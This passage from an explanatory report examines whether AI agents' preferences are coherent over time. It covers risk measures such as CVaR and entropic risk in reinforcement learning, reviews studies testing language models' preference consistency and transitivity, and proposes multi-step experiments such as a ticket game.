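At the start, the agent plans to take the 0, but when it reaches state 1 it prefers the gamble. Viewed from the start, most of the chance of winning 100 lies in the best quarter of outcomes, which CVaR ignores. Viewed from state 1, more than half of that chance falls within the worst three quarters and so counts. An agent that foresees this change would pay up to 3.33 to have the gamble removed in advance. Paying leaves it worse off in every outcome than declining the gamble would.

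### Where dynamic programming fails

Because of these reversals, an agent can't find the best plan for CVaR by ordinary backward reasoning. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method that several later papers adopted. They treated CVaR as a contest with an imaginary adversary that shifts probability towards bad outcomes, within limits set by α. Their method adds a risk level to each state, then works backward to find the best action for each combination of state and risk level.

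Hau and colleagues showed that the method can overstate what is achievable. In their example at level 0.5, the adversary may put any weight between 0 and 1 on state 1. If the agent commits to the gamble, the adversary puts a weight of 0.4 on state 1 and the plan is worth −14. If the agent commits to taking 0, the adversary puts all the weight on state 1 and the plan is worth 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0. But the method lets the agent choose after the adversary has moved, taking the sure 0 when the weight on state 1 is low and the gamble when it is high. The adversary then does best with a weight of 0.6, and the method gives a value of 4, which no policy can achieve. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix this, because the agent would still choose after the adversary.

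The method computes CVaR correctly for a policy that does not depend on the risk level. Hau and colleagues found that a similar method for another measure, entropic value at risk, gives incorrect values even for such a policy. Backward reasoning works for value at risk, the outcome at the edge of the worst α share. But value at risk does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are, and a cautious designer usually cares about those outcomes most.

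Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the error to a conflict between the risk level a policy uses to choose actions and the level needed to score it correctly. In one of their cases, the policy reaches a state with a risk level of 0.5 and takes the action it learned for that level. Scoring the policy correctly requires a level of 1 in that state, but at that level it would have acted differently.

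Godbout and Durand also found a problem that a better algorithm cannot fix. In an example with three actions, agents that start at risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all arrive in the same state with a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. No single policy based only on the state and the current risk level can be best for all three, so they recommend training a separate policy for each starting level.

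### Keeping a threshold from the start

Methods that record how much reward the agent has collected so far avoid these errors. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, set out the formula behind them:

CVaR of total G = max over b of [b − expected shortfall of G below b ÷ α]

Once b is fixed, the agent maximises expected utility, with every total above b counting as b. In the two-stage example at level 0.75, the right threshold is 10. At state 1, an agent with that threshold values the gamble at 0.4 × −50 + 0.6 × 10 = −14, so it takes the 0. It follows the plan it made at the start without acting against its current ranking.

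But the threshold depends on the training environment. If every episode began in state 1, the right threshold would be 100 and training would produce an agent that gambles. Each agent would look like an expected-utility maximiser in its own environment, though the designers gave both agents the same attitude to risk. An observer who used one agent's utility function to predict the other's choices would mispredict them.

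Some systems learn the whole distribution of returns and apply a fixed risk measure afresh at each step, choosing whichever action has the best CVaR from the current state. Moghimi and Ku note that the resulting policy optimises neither the risk of the whole episode nor risk measured step by step. In the two-stage example, such an agent gambles when it reaches state 1, so its plan is worth 0 at the start, although another available plan was worth 3.33.

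A designer can instead build the caution into every step, by taking the CVaR of the next step's CVaR, and so on. Rigter illustrates this with two steps that each have two equally likely transitions. At level 0.5, the whole-episode CVaR is 3, the average of the worst two of the four equally likely final costs, 4 and 2. The step-by-step version counts only the worse transition each time, which gives 4. It is consistent over time, but it can be far more cautious, since over ten such steps it would count only one path in 1,024.

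Under step-by-step CVaR, the measure would fall to 3 if a single draw decided among the same four costs. The agent would therefore pay up to 1 to replace the two draws with one that has identical odds, which would leave it worse off by the fee in every outcome. This agent is dynamically consistent and satisfies Decision-Tree Separability, but it violates Hammond's condition that only the available prospects should matter, not the order of choices and chance events.

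### The entropic measure

The entropic risk measure avoids all of these problems. For a total reward X and a degree of caution β, it is

−(1/β) × ln(expected value of exp(−βX)).

Ranking prospects this way is the same as maximising expected utility with the utility function −exp(−βx), so it satisfies independence. Because exp(−β(x + y)) equals exp(−βx) × exp(−βy), the reward the agent has already collected multiplies every option's expected utility by the same positive factor. That reward doesn't affect the choice, so the agent doesn't need to record it. Computing the measure step by step gives the same answer as computing it for the whole episode. Among continuous, increasing utility functions, only exponential and linear ones let an agent ignore what it has already collected.

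In the two-stage example, an agent with β = 0.02 declines the gamble whether it decides at the start or on arrival, and an agent with β = 0.01 accepts it at both points.

Discounting brings the reversal back. If the discount halves the gamble's payoffs as seen from the start, an agent with β = 0.02 plans as though β were 0.01 and intends to gamble. It then declines on arrival if it applies 0.02 again. To stay consistent, it has to reduce β in step with the discount. Entropic value at risk has a related problem, because β is recalculated for each distribution. Early work on cautious agents used exponential utility, but Rigter says it is hard to shape the costs to get the behavior designers want.

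### Choosing a whole plan or one step at a time

Training that scores entire episodes selects a whole plan as judged from the start, much as a resolute chooser does. An agent that chooses by learned values, each of which takes into account what it will do later, is closer to a sophisticated chooser. Under ordinary discounted reward, the two approaches have the same best policies. Under other objectives they can diverge:

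| Objective | Policy selected for whole episodes | Same objective applied afresh at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.9 per step | waits for 15 | waits for 15 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | waits for 15 | takes 10 |
| CVaR at level 0.75 | takes the sure 0 | gambles |
| Entropic measure, β = 0.02, no discount | takes the sure 0 | takes the sure 0 |

Training on whole episodes therefore makes an agent stick to plans even under objectives that would otherwise lead to reversals. But this depends on where the episodes start. If some begin in state 1 and others only pass through it, a policy that depends only on the state must use the same rule for both. Many practical algorithms, including PPO and A2C, which Cullen and colleagues used, combine the approaches by using learned values to evaluate the actions of a separately trained policy.

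### Approximate values

Everything so far assumes exact optimisation, which real agents rarely achieve. Pitis proves that for any preferences satisfying his axioms, some reward with a fixed discount ranks the best policy first and gives it the correct value. However, the same reward can rank worse policies in the wrong order.

In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high path worth 50, a middle path worth 0 and a low path worth 100. It can jump down a level but can't climb back. With a discount of 0.9, a reward that values the best behaviour correctly also values staying on the high path at −30 and staying on the middle path at −20, which reverses their true order. This doesn't affect an exact optimiser, because it goes down to the low path. But an agent that hasn't learned how to get there would choose the middle path over the high one and get 0 instead of 50. Pitis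 thinks general-purpose preferences may be so complex that no intelligent agent ever finds the best policy.

Errors in learned values can also recreate the delivery robot's cycle. Suppose each permit is worth 5, but the agent has learned a separate value for each swap and overrates all three at 5.05, including one that carries a fee of 0.05. It will go round the cycle and lose 0.05 each time. If the agent is still learning, the fee lowers its estimate for that swap from 5.05 to 5. The correction then spreads to the other swaps, and the agent stops after a few rounds. If training is over, it keeps going round. An agent that compared one stored value for each permit could not get into a cycle.

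### Search that stops early

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) uses search that stops early, like AlphaZero's, as a general model of limited rationality. The agent analyses a shortened decision tree, using estimates in place of outcomes where it has cut branches off. After acting, it drops the parts of the tree it can no longer reach, extends what remains, and chooses again.

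Such an agent can abandon a plan without any change in its preferences. Suppose a chess program starts a manoeuvre that seems to win a knight. Two moves later, its search extends further into the game and shows that taking the knight loses the queen, so the program turns back. It has wasted two moves, but this isn't a money pump, because the later search result wasn't available when the program started the manoeuvre.

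Hammond observes that if we count only what an agent does at each choice point, dynamic consistency holds automatically, because there is no earlier intention for a choice to contradict. This definition is legitimate, but an agent can satisfy it and still waste moves.

Hammond argues, however, that even a slightly sophisticated agent should try to estimate what each position will turn out to be worth, and should sometimes refine its model before choosing. For example, a village planning to deepen its well might first survey the groundwater, in case the deeper well would drain its neighbours'. AlphaZero's training serves a similar purpose, because its value function learns from the results of finished games. If the estimates are right on average, the planner will still change its mind, but nobody can exploit those changes, because that would require errors in a predictable direction.

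### Rewards for acts

Coherence arguments usually assume that an agent's reward depends only on outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to refuse certain acts, such as killing, however much good the act would do. Suppose a painkiller would cure a patient's headache but has a 50% chance of killing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent when the drug works and punishes it heavily when the patient dies. Barrington would punish the agent for prescribing the drug even when it works. Another option is to train two modules, one that maximises reward and one that vetoes the first's unacceptable proposals.

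A ban on every act with any risk of killing would forbid driving to the shops. Barrington therefore has the agent estimate how badly each act can be expected to violate its duties, and round the estimate so that small risks become zero. The agent then chooses by expected value among acts that have the same rounded estimate.

This rule, which rounds a 1% risk of killing to zero, violates independence. For example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and not pulling it has no bad effect. Under the rule, Ronnie should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake, even though he should not pull it if he knows the next chamber is loaded or if he knows it is empty.

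Suppose someone offers to open the gun and show Ronnie what is inside. He can predict that he won't pull the trigger whatever he sees, so he would rather not look and would pay a little to keep the gun closed. An agent trained on rewards for acts could do the same. If its state includes what it knows, the Bellman equation applies and the agent pursues its reward consistently over time, but it still pays to stay ignorant.

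Barrington replies to such arguments that an absolutist doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, so accepting a worse outcome need not be a loss by the absolutist's own standards. He adds that training wouldn't remove the behaviour, because the reward function penalises the forbidden act. Both points hold here. Ronnie's free alternative was to look and then pull the trigger anyway, which would sometimes mean knowingly killing someone. But a designer might still not want a safety system to have a reason to avoid learning whether its acts are dangerous.

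The rounding rule also has to account for past risks. If Ronnie spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger 100 times, the rule rounds each pull's 1% risk of killing Amber to zero, but the chance of killing her over all 100 pulls is about 63%. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The agent's later choices would then depend on risks it has already run, as Machina thought they could, and its designers would have to include a record of those risks in the policy's input.

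## What single-choice tests find

Researchers cannot determine how coherent a particular system is from the mathematics of training objectives, so they have tested language models directly, mostly by asking them to choose between two options in a fresh prompt each time. The results show whether a model's separate answers are consistent with each other. They are only indirect evidence of whether a model would be coherent over a series of choices, because no answer in these tests depends on an earlier one.

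### Turning answers into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the comparisons likely to be most informative.

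They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one answer to the next. In their version, outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 0.5 and both variances are 1, the formula gives x a 64% chance. It gives the same 64% if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 4. One pair of outcomes therefore can't distinguish a weak preference from a stronger but noisier one. Comparisons with many other outcomes can, provided that a single set of utilities fits them all. The researchers checked this by predicting answers that they had left out of the fit.

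A language model computes its probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. If a model's weights are public, researchers can read the logits directly instead of sampling answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for "A" and "B", which gave them the exact odds of each answer. The logits for a single prompt always form a complete and transitive ranking because they are numbers, so cycles and preferential gaps can only appear when an experimenter compares different prompts.

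### Noise, indifference and preferential gaps

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that the model answers "A" to express indifference when it has to choose. In similar cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Treating such answers as a 50–50 split also made the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices.

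Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, where indifference is the only sensible attitude, and most models strongly favoured one label. So an indifferent model may well answer "A" every time, but that answer pattern doesn't show that a model is indifferent. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose $3,010 over the car, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the round number in the prompt were its exact price for the car. It probably gives the same answer over a range of sums, which would happen if it had a preferential gap, or if it had a weak preference and a stronger bias towards the label "A".

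Logits can help separate these two explanations. Suppose the label "A" adds 2 to an option's logit, and a preference for the money adds 0.5. "A" then leads by 2.5 when the money is listed first and by 1.5 when the car is. The most likely answer is "A" both times, but half the difference between the two leads is 0.5, which recovers the preference. If this figure rises steadily as the experimenter adds dollars, the label bias was masking a weak preference. If it stays near zero over a range of sums, although the model clearly prefers more money to less, the model's choices fit a preferential gap.

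Buchanan and Foster's data nearly provide this test. In seven open-weight models, a simple formula based on return and risk accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected figure. These models seem to have weak preferences between similar portfolios rather than gaps. However, all the portfolios vary in the same two numerical features, and gaps are more likely between things as different as a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

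Sampled answers are much less precise. If a model chooses between two options at random, each option will get between 6 and 14 of 20 answers about 96% of the time. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.50 from one of 0.52 would take roughly 10,000 answers at each price. Ten or 20 answers per pair are enough to detect clear preferences, but too few to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by adding a dollar to one option.

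Offering "Indifferent" as a third answer doesn't solve the problem. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) allowed it in *Sparks of Rationality* and printed some of the models' reasoning. Asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote that it was hard to say without knowing the interest rate, and eventually answered "Indifferent". That is closer to being unable to compare the options than to finding them equally good. When offered $20 or $30, it reasoned that it could not receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

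Fitting a different formula doesn't help if the formula still assumes that every option has a utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses a single number, α, to measure how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it more reliably chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In simulations, Helzner could estimate α well while learning little about the agent's beliefs and utilities. He acknowledges that theories which allow incomparable options fall outside this framework. He also notes that pairwise choices may not reveal which axiom an agent violates. For example, the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices, usually taken as a violation of independence, by supposing that some options are incomparable.

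### Consistency checks without an answer key

Another approach tests whether any utility function could produce a set of answers. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using representation theorems that apply to a finite number of choices. The experimenter doesn't need correct answers or assumptions about what the model values. They check stated probabilities for a Dutch book and test preferences with a theorem by Sydney Afriat about purchases.

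Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8. The first purchase implies that it prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite. No utility function that always favours having more can explain both purchases.

The usual score for such data is the largest fraction of the budget that can be treated as available without making the choices contradict each other. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the choices are consistent, apart from some exact ties. Here it is 0.8, because with less than $8 of each $10 the model could not have afforded the other basket. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in four kinds of spending decision. He points out that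 those tests involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so tests with more of both might catch more inconsistencies.

A third theorem, from Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers choices under uncertainty. It can be used to test whether one set of probabilities and one utility function with diminishing returns could explain how an agent divides money among bets on different events. Such a test would catch a model whose beliefs and preferences are each consistent but which doesn't combine them properly. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

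These checks are exact for the data they use, so if the answers pass, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate that standard of rationality. But passing means only that some utility function fits the answers. An agent with preferential gaps would pass if it happened to settle every gap in line with one utility function, but if it chose at random within the gaps, it might fail and look merely inconsistent.

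Andrews also treats disagreement between two wordings of the same problem as a violation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of options. Averaging gives a better estimate of a stable preference, if there is one, while counting every disagreement better predicts how the model will behave when a customer rewords a question. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role within each batch of questions, since answers given as a biotechnology expert and as an economist may not belong to a single agent.

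### Larger models and fewer cycles

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models and found that more capable models made more coherent choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, and classifiers trained on the larger models' internal activity could predict those utilities fairly well.

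Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries by their expected utility, both when the odds were stated, such as a 50% chance of $100, and when the model had to estimate them. For example, the value a model placed on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average of the values it placed on individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. But this closeness is averaged over many lotteries, so a model could score well and still make the ticket holder's pair of choices.

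The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues use confidence as a proxy for completeness, measuring how reliably a model picks the same outcome when the question is repeated and the options are reordered. Low confidence could come from noise, indifference or a gap in the model's preferences. High confidence shows that a model can be decisive, but they acknowledge that its answers could still be arbitrary. Their cycle and prediction tests are meant to rule that out.

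They also checked whether the utilities predict behaviour outside the two-option format. One open-ended question was which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities capture something real, but predictions based on them would often be wrong.

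### Raising one feature by degrees

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) disputes the claim that coherence emerges with scale. It argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that a better test is whether preferences carry over when the reasons for them get stronger. For example, if a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to A, it should prefer the improved A to B.

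For each statement taken from the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote seven versions, or tiers, in which one valued feature grew gradually stronger. The original statement was the fourth tier. GPT-5.5 then compared the tiers in pairs, argued for and against each step being a real improvement, and ranked all seven. Of 146 such seven-tier ladders, 100 were kept.

The researchers compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 10 times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as that statement improved. A curve is strictly monotone if it never falls from one tier to the next. The table gives the results for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on, and the share of curves that showed a statistically significant trend across tiers.

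| Model | Strictly monotone, reasoning off | Strictly monotone, reasoning on | Significant trend, off | Significant trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

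GPT-5.4 Mini does better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the smallest version with reasoning does better than either larger one without it. Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, reached 60.0% without reasoning. These results are evidence against the idea that coherence simply grows with size. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

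Badly ordered ladders are unlikely to explain the failures. When the researchers asked the models to compare two tiers of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model that drops the better version when the alternative is a fixed statement usually contradicts its own direct comparison. But Ajayi and colleagues accept that some neighbouring tiers may be too similar for models to tell apart.

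Strict monotonicity is also a demanding measure, because a curve fails if it dips at any of six steps. On average across the 16 configurations tested, 59.5% of curves passed. If the steps failed independently, each would have passed without a dip about 92% of the time.

In another respect the measure is lenient, because a curve passes if the model never changes its answer. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves were monotone, but 42% showed no significant trend, so at least 22% must have passed without a detectable response to the feature. A fixed answer may be sensible, since someone might reasonably choose to save a child's life over any pay rise. But a model can score highly by holding a fixed view about each pair as well as by weighing the feature consistently. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of curves with a trend in all six models, so some of the improvement from reasoning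 may come from more fixed answers.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because the training text contains real disagreement about these subjects. However, the final set had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom, too few to support that explanation.

The two studies conflict less than their titles imply. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid a cycle among them. The ladders test much finer differences, where a small inconsistency can reverse a choice. Together, the results suggest that large models rank very different outcomes fairly stably and similar ones much less so. Neither study covers the strongest models now in use.

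### The four axioms and simple gambles

Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms with their own questions and scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher across several model families and sizes. Models that answered immediately often failed even basic requirements, so the researchers left them out of later analyses of preferences.

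In one of those analyses, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning on, it switched sharply at about the point where the gamble's expected payoff exceeded the sure sum. Maximising expected money satisfies all four axioms, so a model can pass tests about money by calculating expected payoffs. Such a model would also avoid the ticket holder's mistake. It would keep a surviving ticket, because an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 on average, and would not need the seal. But it could not use a similar calculation to compare a friendship with a career.

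The same model nearly stopped gambling when the prompt told it to pretend to be afraid. Emotional prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly, but they changed the preferences a great deal. Money-pump arguments assume that an agent's preferences stay fixed. That assumption may fail for a language-model agent, even one that is coherent at every point, because it reads text written by other people as it works.

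Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used gambles designed to produce cyclic preferences in people. One set has five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer the larger prize at each step from one gamble to the next, but may prefer the last gamble to the first. The researchers tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on these choices in six formats, with 60,000 trials in total.

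Since the models' answers varied, Song and colleagues tested two versions of transitivity:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time.
- The mixture model: each answer comes from a transitive ranking, but the model may use a different ranking each time.

Of 600 statistical comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and 10 of those were against the mixture model. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions. Six came from the format that showed probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

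The two versions have different consequences for exploitation. Goldstein's example of four orderly rankings satisfies the mixture model, but a language model that always gave its likeliest answer under it would still choose in a cycle. Weak stochastic transitivity rules out such cycles, and it failed only once. But a model that responded only to an option's position would also satisfy both versions, because it would pick each gamble half the time once the researchers combined both orders. This could help explain why the base models did so well, though Song and colleagues suggest that instruction training made the other models' answers more variable.

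Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models that answer without reasoning, using portfolios described by their average return and risk. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They use several terms differently from this report. Their "completeness" measures only whether a model replies with one of the labels offered, so it does not measure preferential gaps. Their "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is not the independence axiom, requires the odds of choosing one portfolio over another to stay the same when the experimenter adds a third that is worse than both. The table shows scores for four of the 12 models, where 1 is perfect.

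| Model | Treats identical options alike | Transitivity | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score of the 12. Adding a decoy, an option that nobody should want, had a much larger effect. On this scale, a score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 to a change of about 17%. Such a change does not necessarily reverse a strong preference. Buchanan and Foster find that the models' rankings were fairly stable even when the strength of their preferences was not. When two options are close, however, someone who controls which options are offered may be able to change the choice by adding a decoy.

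### From separate answers to a series of choices

Suppose a test shows that a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A money pump requires preferences like these, but the test doesn't show what the model would do in one. Myopic and sophisticated agents could both give these answers, yet they behave differently in the permit office's simple pump.

The preferences also have to be strong enough that the model would pay a fee to act on them. None of these studies charged the model for switching between options, so slight preferences could produce a cycle that disappears once each trade has a fee. To test this, an experimenter would have to make the preferred option slightly worse at each step and check whether the model still chose it.

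An agent with a low rate of cycles may still be exploitable. Five hundred outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would leave about 20,000 cycles. An exploiter needs only one that works, although some would come from noise and most would involve trades that nobody is likely to offer.

A model with no cyclic preferences can still lose money, as the ticket holder can. Questions about lotteries would show that the ticket holder violates independence, but not whether it would pay for the seal or refuse both offers. A resolute holder would fail this static test even though it loses no money.

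Single choices are least informative about preferential gaps. In a fresh prompt, the agent has not yet turned down any options, so Thornley's rule for avoiding losses has no effect. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that follows the rule from one that accepts any trade it has no preference against.

Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and excluded models whose answers showed no consistent pattern. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, and the choices of more capable models fitted it better. A hyperbolic discounter may abandon its plan to wait, but every question measured the delay from the present. To test whether GPT-4o would do this, an experimenter would have to let it choose to wait, move the date forward, and offer the earlier payment again.

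## What multi-step tests find

A test of sequential coherence, such as checking whether GPT-4o keeps to a plan to wait, needs two answers from the same agent: a plan stated at the start and a later choice, with a delay or a chance event between them. The agent has to know the whole decision tree from the start. The experimenter also needs to know what the agent chooses when it faces the later choice on its own, and has to repeat everything many times because language models usually sample their answers. Published experiments on language models tend to lack at least one of these features, most often the plan stated at the start.

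### The ticket game as an experiment

The ticket game works as a test even without the seal. The experimenter tells a language-model agent about the two draws, their odds and the organiser's offer of 3,000, and the agent then answers in four settings.

- Instruction: before the first draw, it gives a binding order to hold or sell a surviving ticket.
- Arrival: it gives no order, the ticket survives, and it holds or sells.
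- Fresh choice: in a new conversation that mentions no first draw, it chooses between 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000.
- Menu: in another new conversation, it chooses once between a 0.20 chance of 4,000 and a 0.25 chance of 3,000.

| Agent | Instruction | Arrival | Fresh choice | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, prefers the gamble | hold | hold | hold | 0.20 chance of 4,000 |
| Coherent, prefers the cash | sell | sell | sell | 0.25 chance of 3,000 |
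| Naive or sophisticated ticket holder | hold | sell | sell | 0.20 chance of 4,000 |
| Resolute ticket holder | hold | hold | sell | 0.20 chance of 4,000 |

An agent that instructs itself to hold but sells on arrival is dynamically inconsistent. One that holds on arrival but sells in the fresh choice violates Decision-Tree Separability. An agent whose instruction differs from its menu choice treats a two-stage lottery differently from a single draw with the same overall odds. An agent with the majority preferences from Kahneman and Tversky gives conflicting answers in the last two columns, so its answer must change somewhere between the menu and the fresh choice, and its answers in the other two settings show where.

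The naive and sophisticated ticket holders share a row because they make the same choices. The experimenter can tell them apart by asking the agent before the draw what it expects to do with a surviving ticket, or by offering it the seal.

Economists have run versions of these comparisons on people. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) compared choices made after surviving an earlier risk with the same choice made without one. The options were £8 for sure or a 0.8 chance of £14. The first group faced no earlier risk. The second had to pick one square out of eight, six of which ended the game with nothing. The third had to pick six squares out of eight, one of which ended the game with nothing. Players in the second and third groups therefore had a one in four chance of reaching the choice. Among those who chose, 56% of the first group took the gamble, compared with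 48% of the second and 52% of the third. The differences were not statistically significant.

The same people clearly violated independence in hypothetical questions. About 53% took the riskier option when the safer one was certain, and about 88% did when all the chances were much smaller. If they had counted the risk they had just survived, as Machina recommends, roughly 88% should have gambled after the first draw, but only half did. With 144 choices, the experiment could have missed a shift of ten percentage points, but not a shift of 35.

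People's choices seem to depend on whether they decide before or after uncertainty resolves. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money and found violations of timing independence, which requires an agent to choose the same way in both cases. Hey and Paradiso, in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, also concluded that people do not satisfy it. In the ticket game, a person who violated timing independence would give one instruction in advance and choose differently on reaching the decision.

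These experiments are much easier to run with a language model. In the squares experiment, only 96 of the 329 people who faced an earlier risk got through to make a choice. Each person made just one paid choice, because a second would have turned the experiment into a larger decision tree. With a model, the experimenter can copy the conversation just before the draw, ask one copy for an instruction, and let the other continue to the choice.

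For choices about time, the equivalent comparison uses a delay in place of the draw, and it involves two separate properties. An agent's preferences are stationary if, on a single day, it ranks two dated payments the same way when both are delayed by the same amount. They are time consistent if it ranks payments on fixed calendar dates the same way when it chooses again later. Halevy measured both properties in people in *Time Consistency* (2015). At least half of his subjects were time consistent, but a quarter of those did not have stationary preferences, while about half of the inconsistent subjects did. The hyperbolic pattern that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o is a failure of stationarity, so it is weak evidence about whether the model would abandon a plan to wait.

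### Other reasons for a changed answer

An agent may change its answer because it has learned something. In a well-known experiment, about half of the subjects chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did when the day came. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that consistent people could produce much the same pattern, so it need not reflect a loss of self-control. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will have overeaten and will prefer the healthy snack by 5 units of utility, and an 80% chance that they will prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. A week ahead, the healthy snack is the better choice, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. On the day, people know which snack they prefer, and four in five switch to the unhealthy one.

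Strack and Taubinsky also estimate present bias from one made-up dataset on how people divide work between two dates, using 14 sets of assumptions about what people learn and how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. The estimates range from 0.15 to 8.17, where 1 means no bias and lower numbers mean a stronger pull towards the present. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, when options lie on a single scale and the agent has one favourite point on it, a reversal rules out a consistent agent only if the later ranking is always the opposite of the earlier one.

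The ticket game avoids most of this problem, because whether the ticket survives gives no information about the second draw. But the agent has to believe this, and it might instead take the offer of 3,000 as a sign that the organiser knows something, or think a surviving ticket is lucky. The experimenter can check by asking the agent for the odds of the second draw in a separate copy of the conversation.

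Forgotten context can also change an answer. If the rules appeared many pages earlier, the agent may sell because it no longer accounts for the 0.8, so the experimenter should repeat the whole tree at each choice. Repeating the tree does not remove the effect of the agent's own words. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) presents a model of planning in which a language model's accumulating output keeps shifting its internal plan before that plan settles. An agent that writes a long answer about its instruction may therefore reach the later choice with a different plan, even though the tree is the same. A control group could write an equally long answer about something else. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, a study of 20 models, found that memory of earlier choices did not stabilise their preferences,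 so the experimenter cannot assume that a record of past choices will steady the agent.

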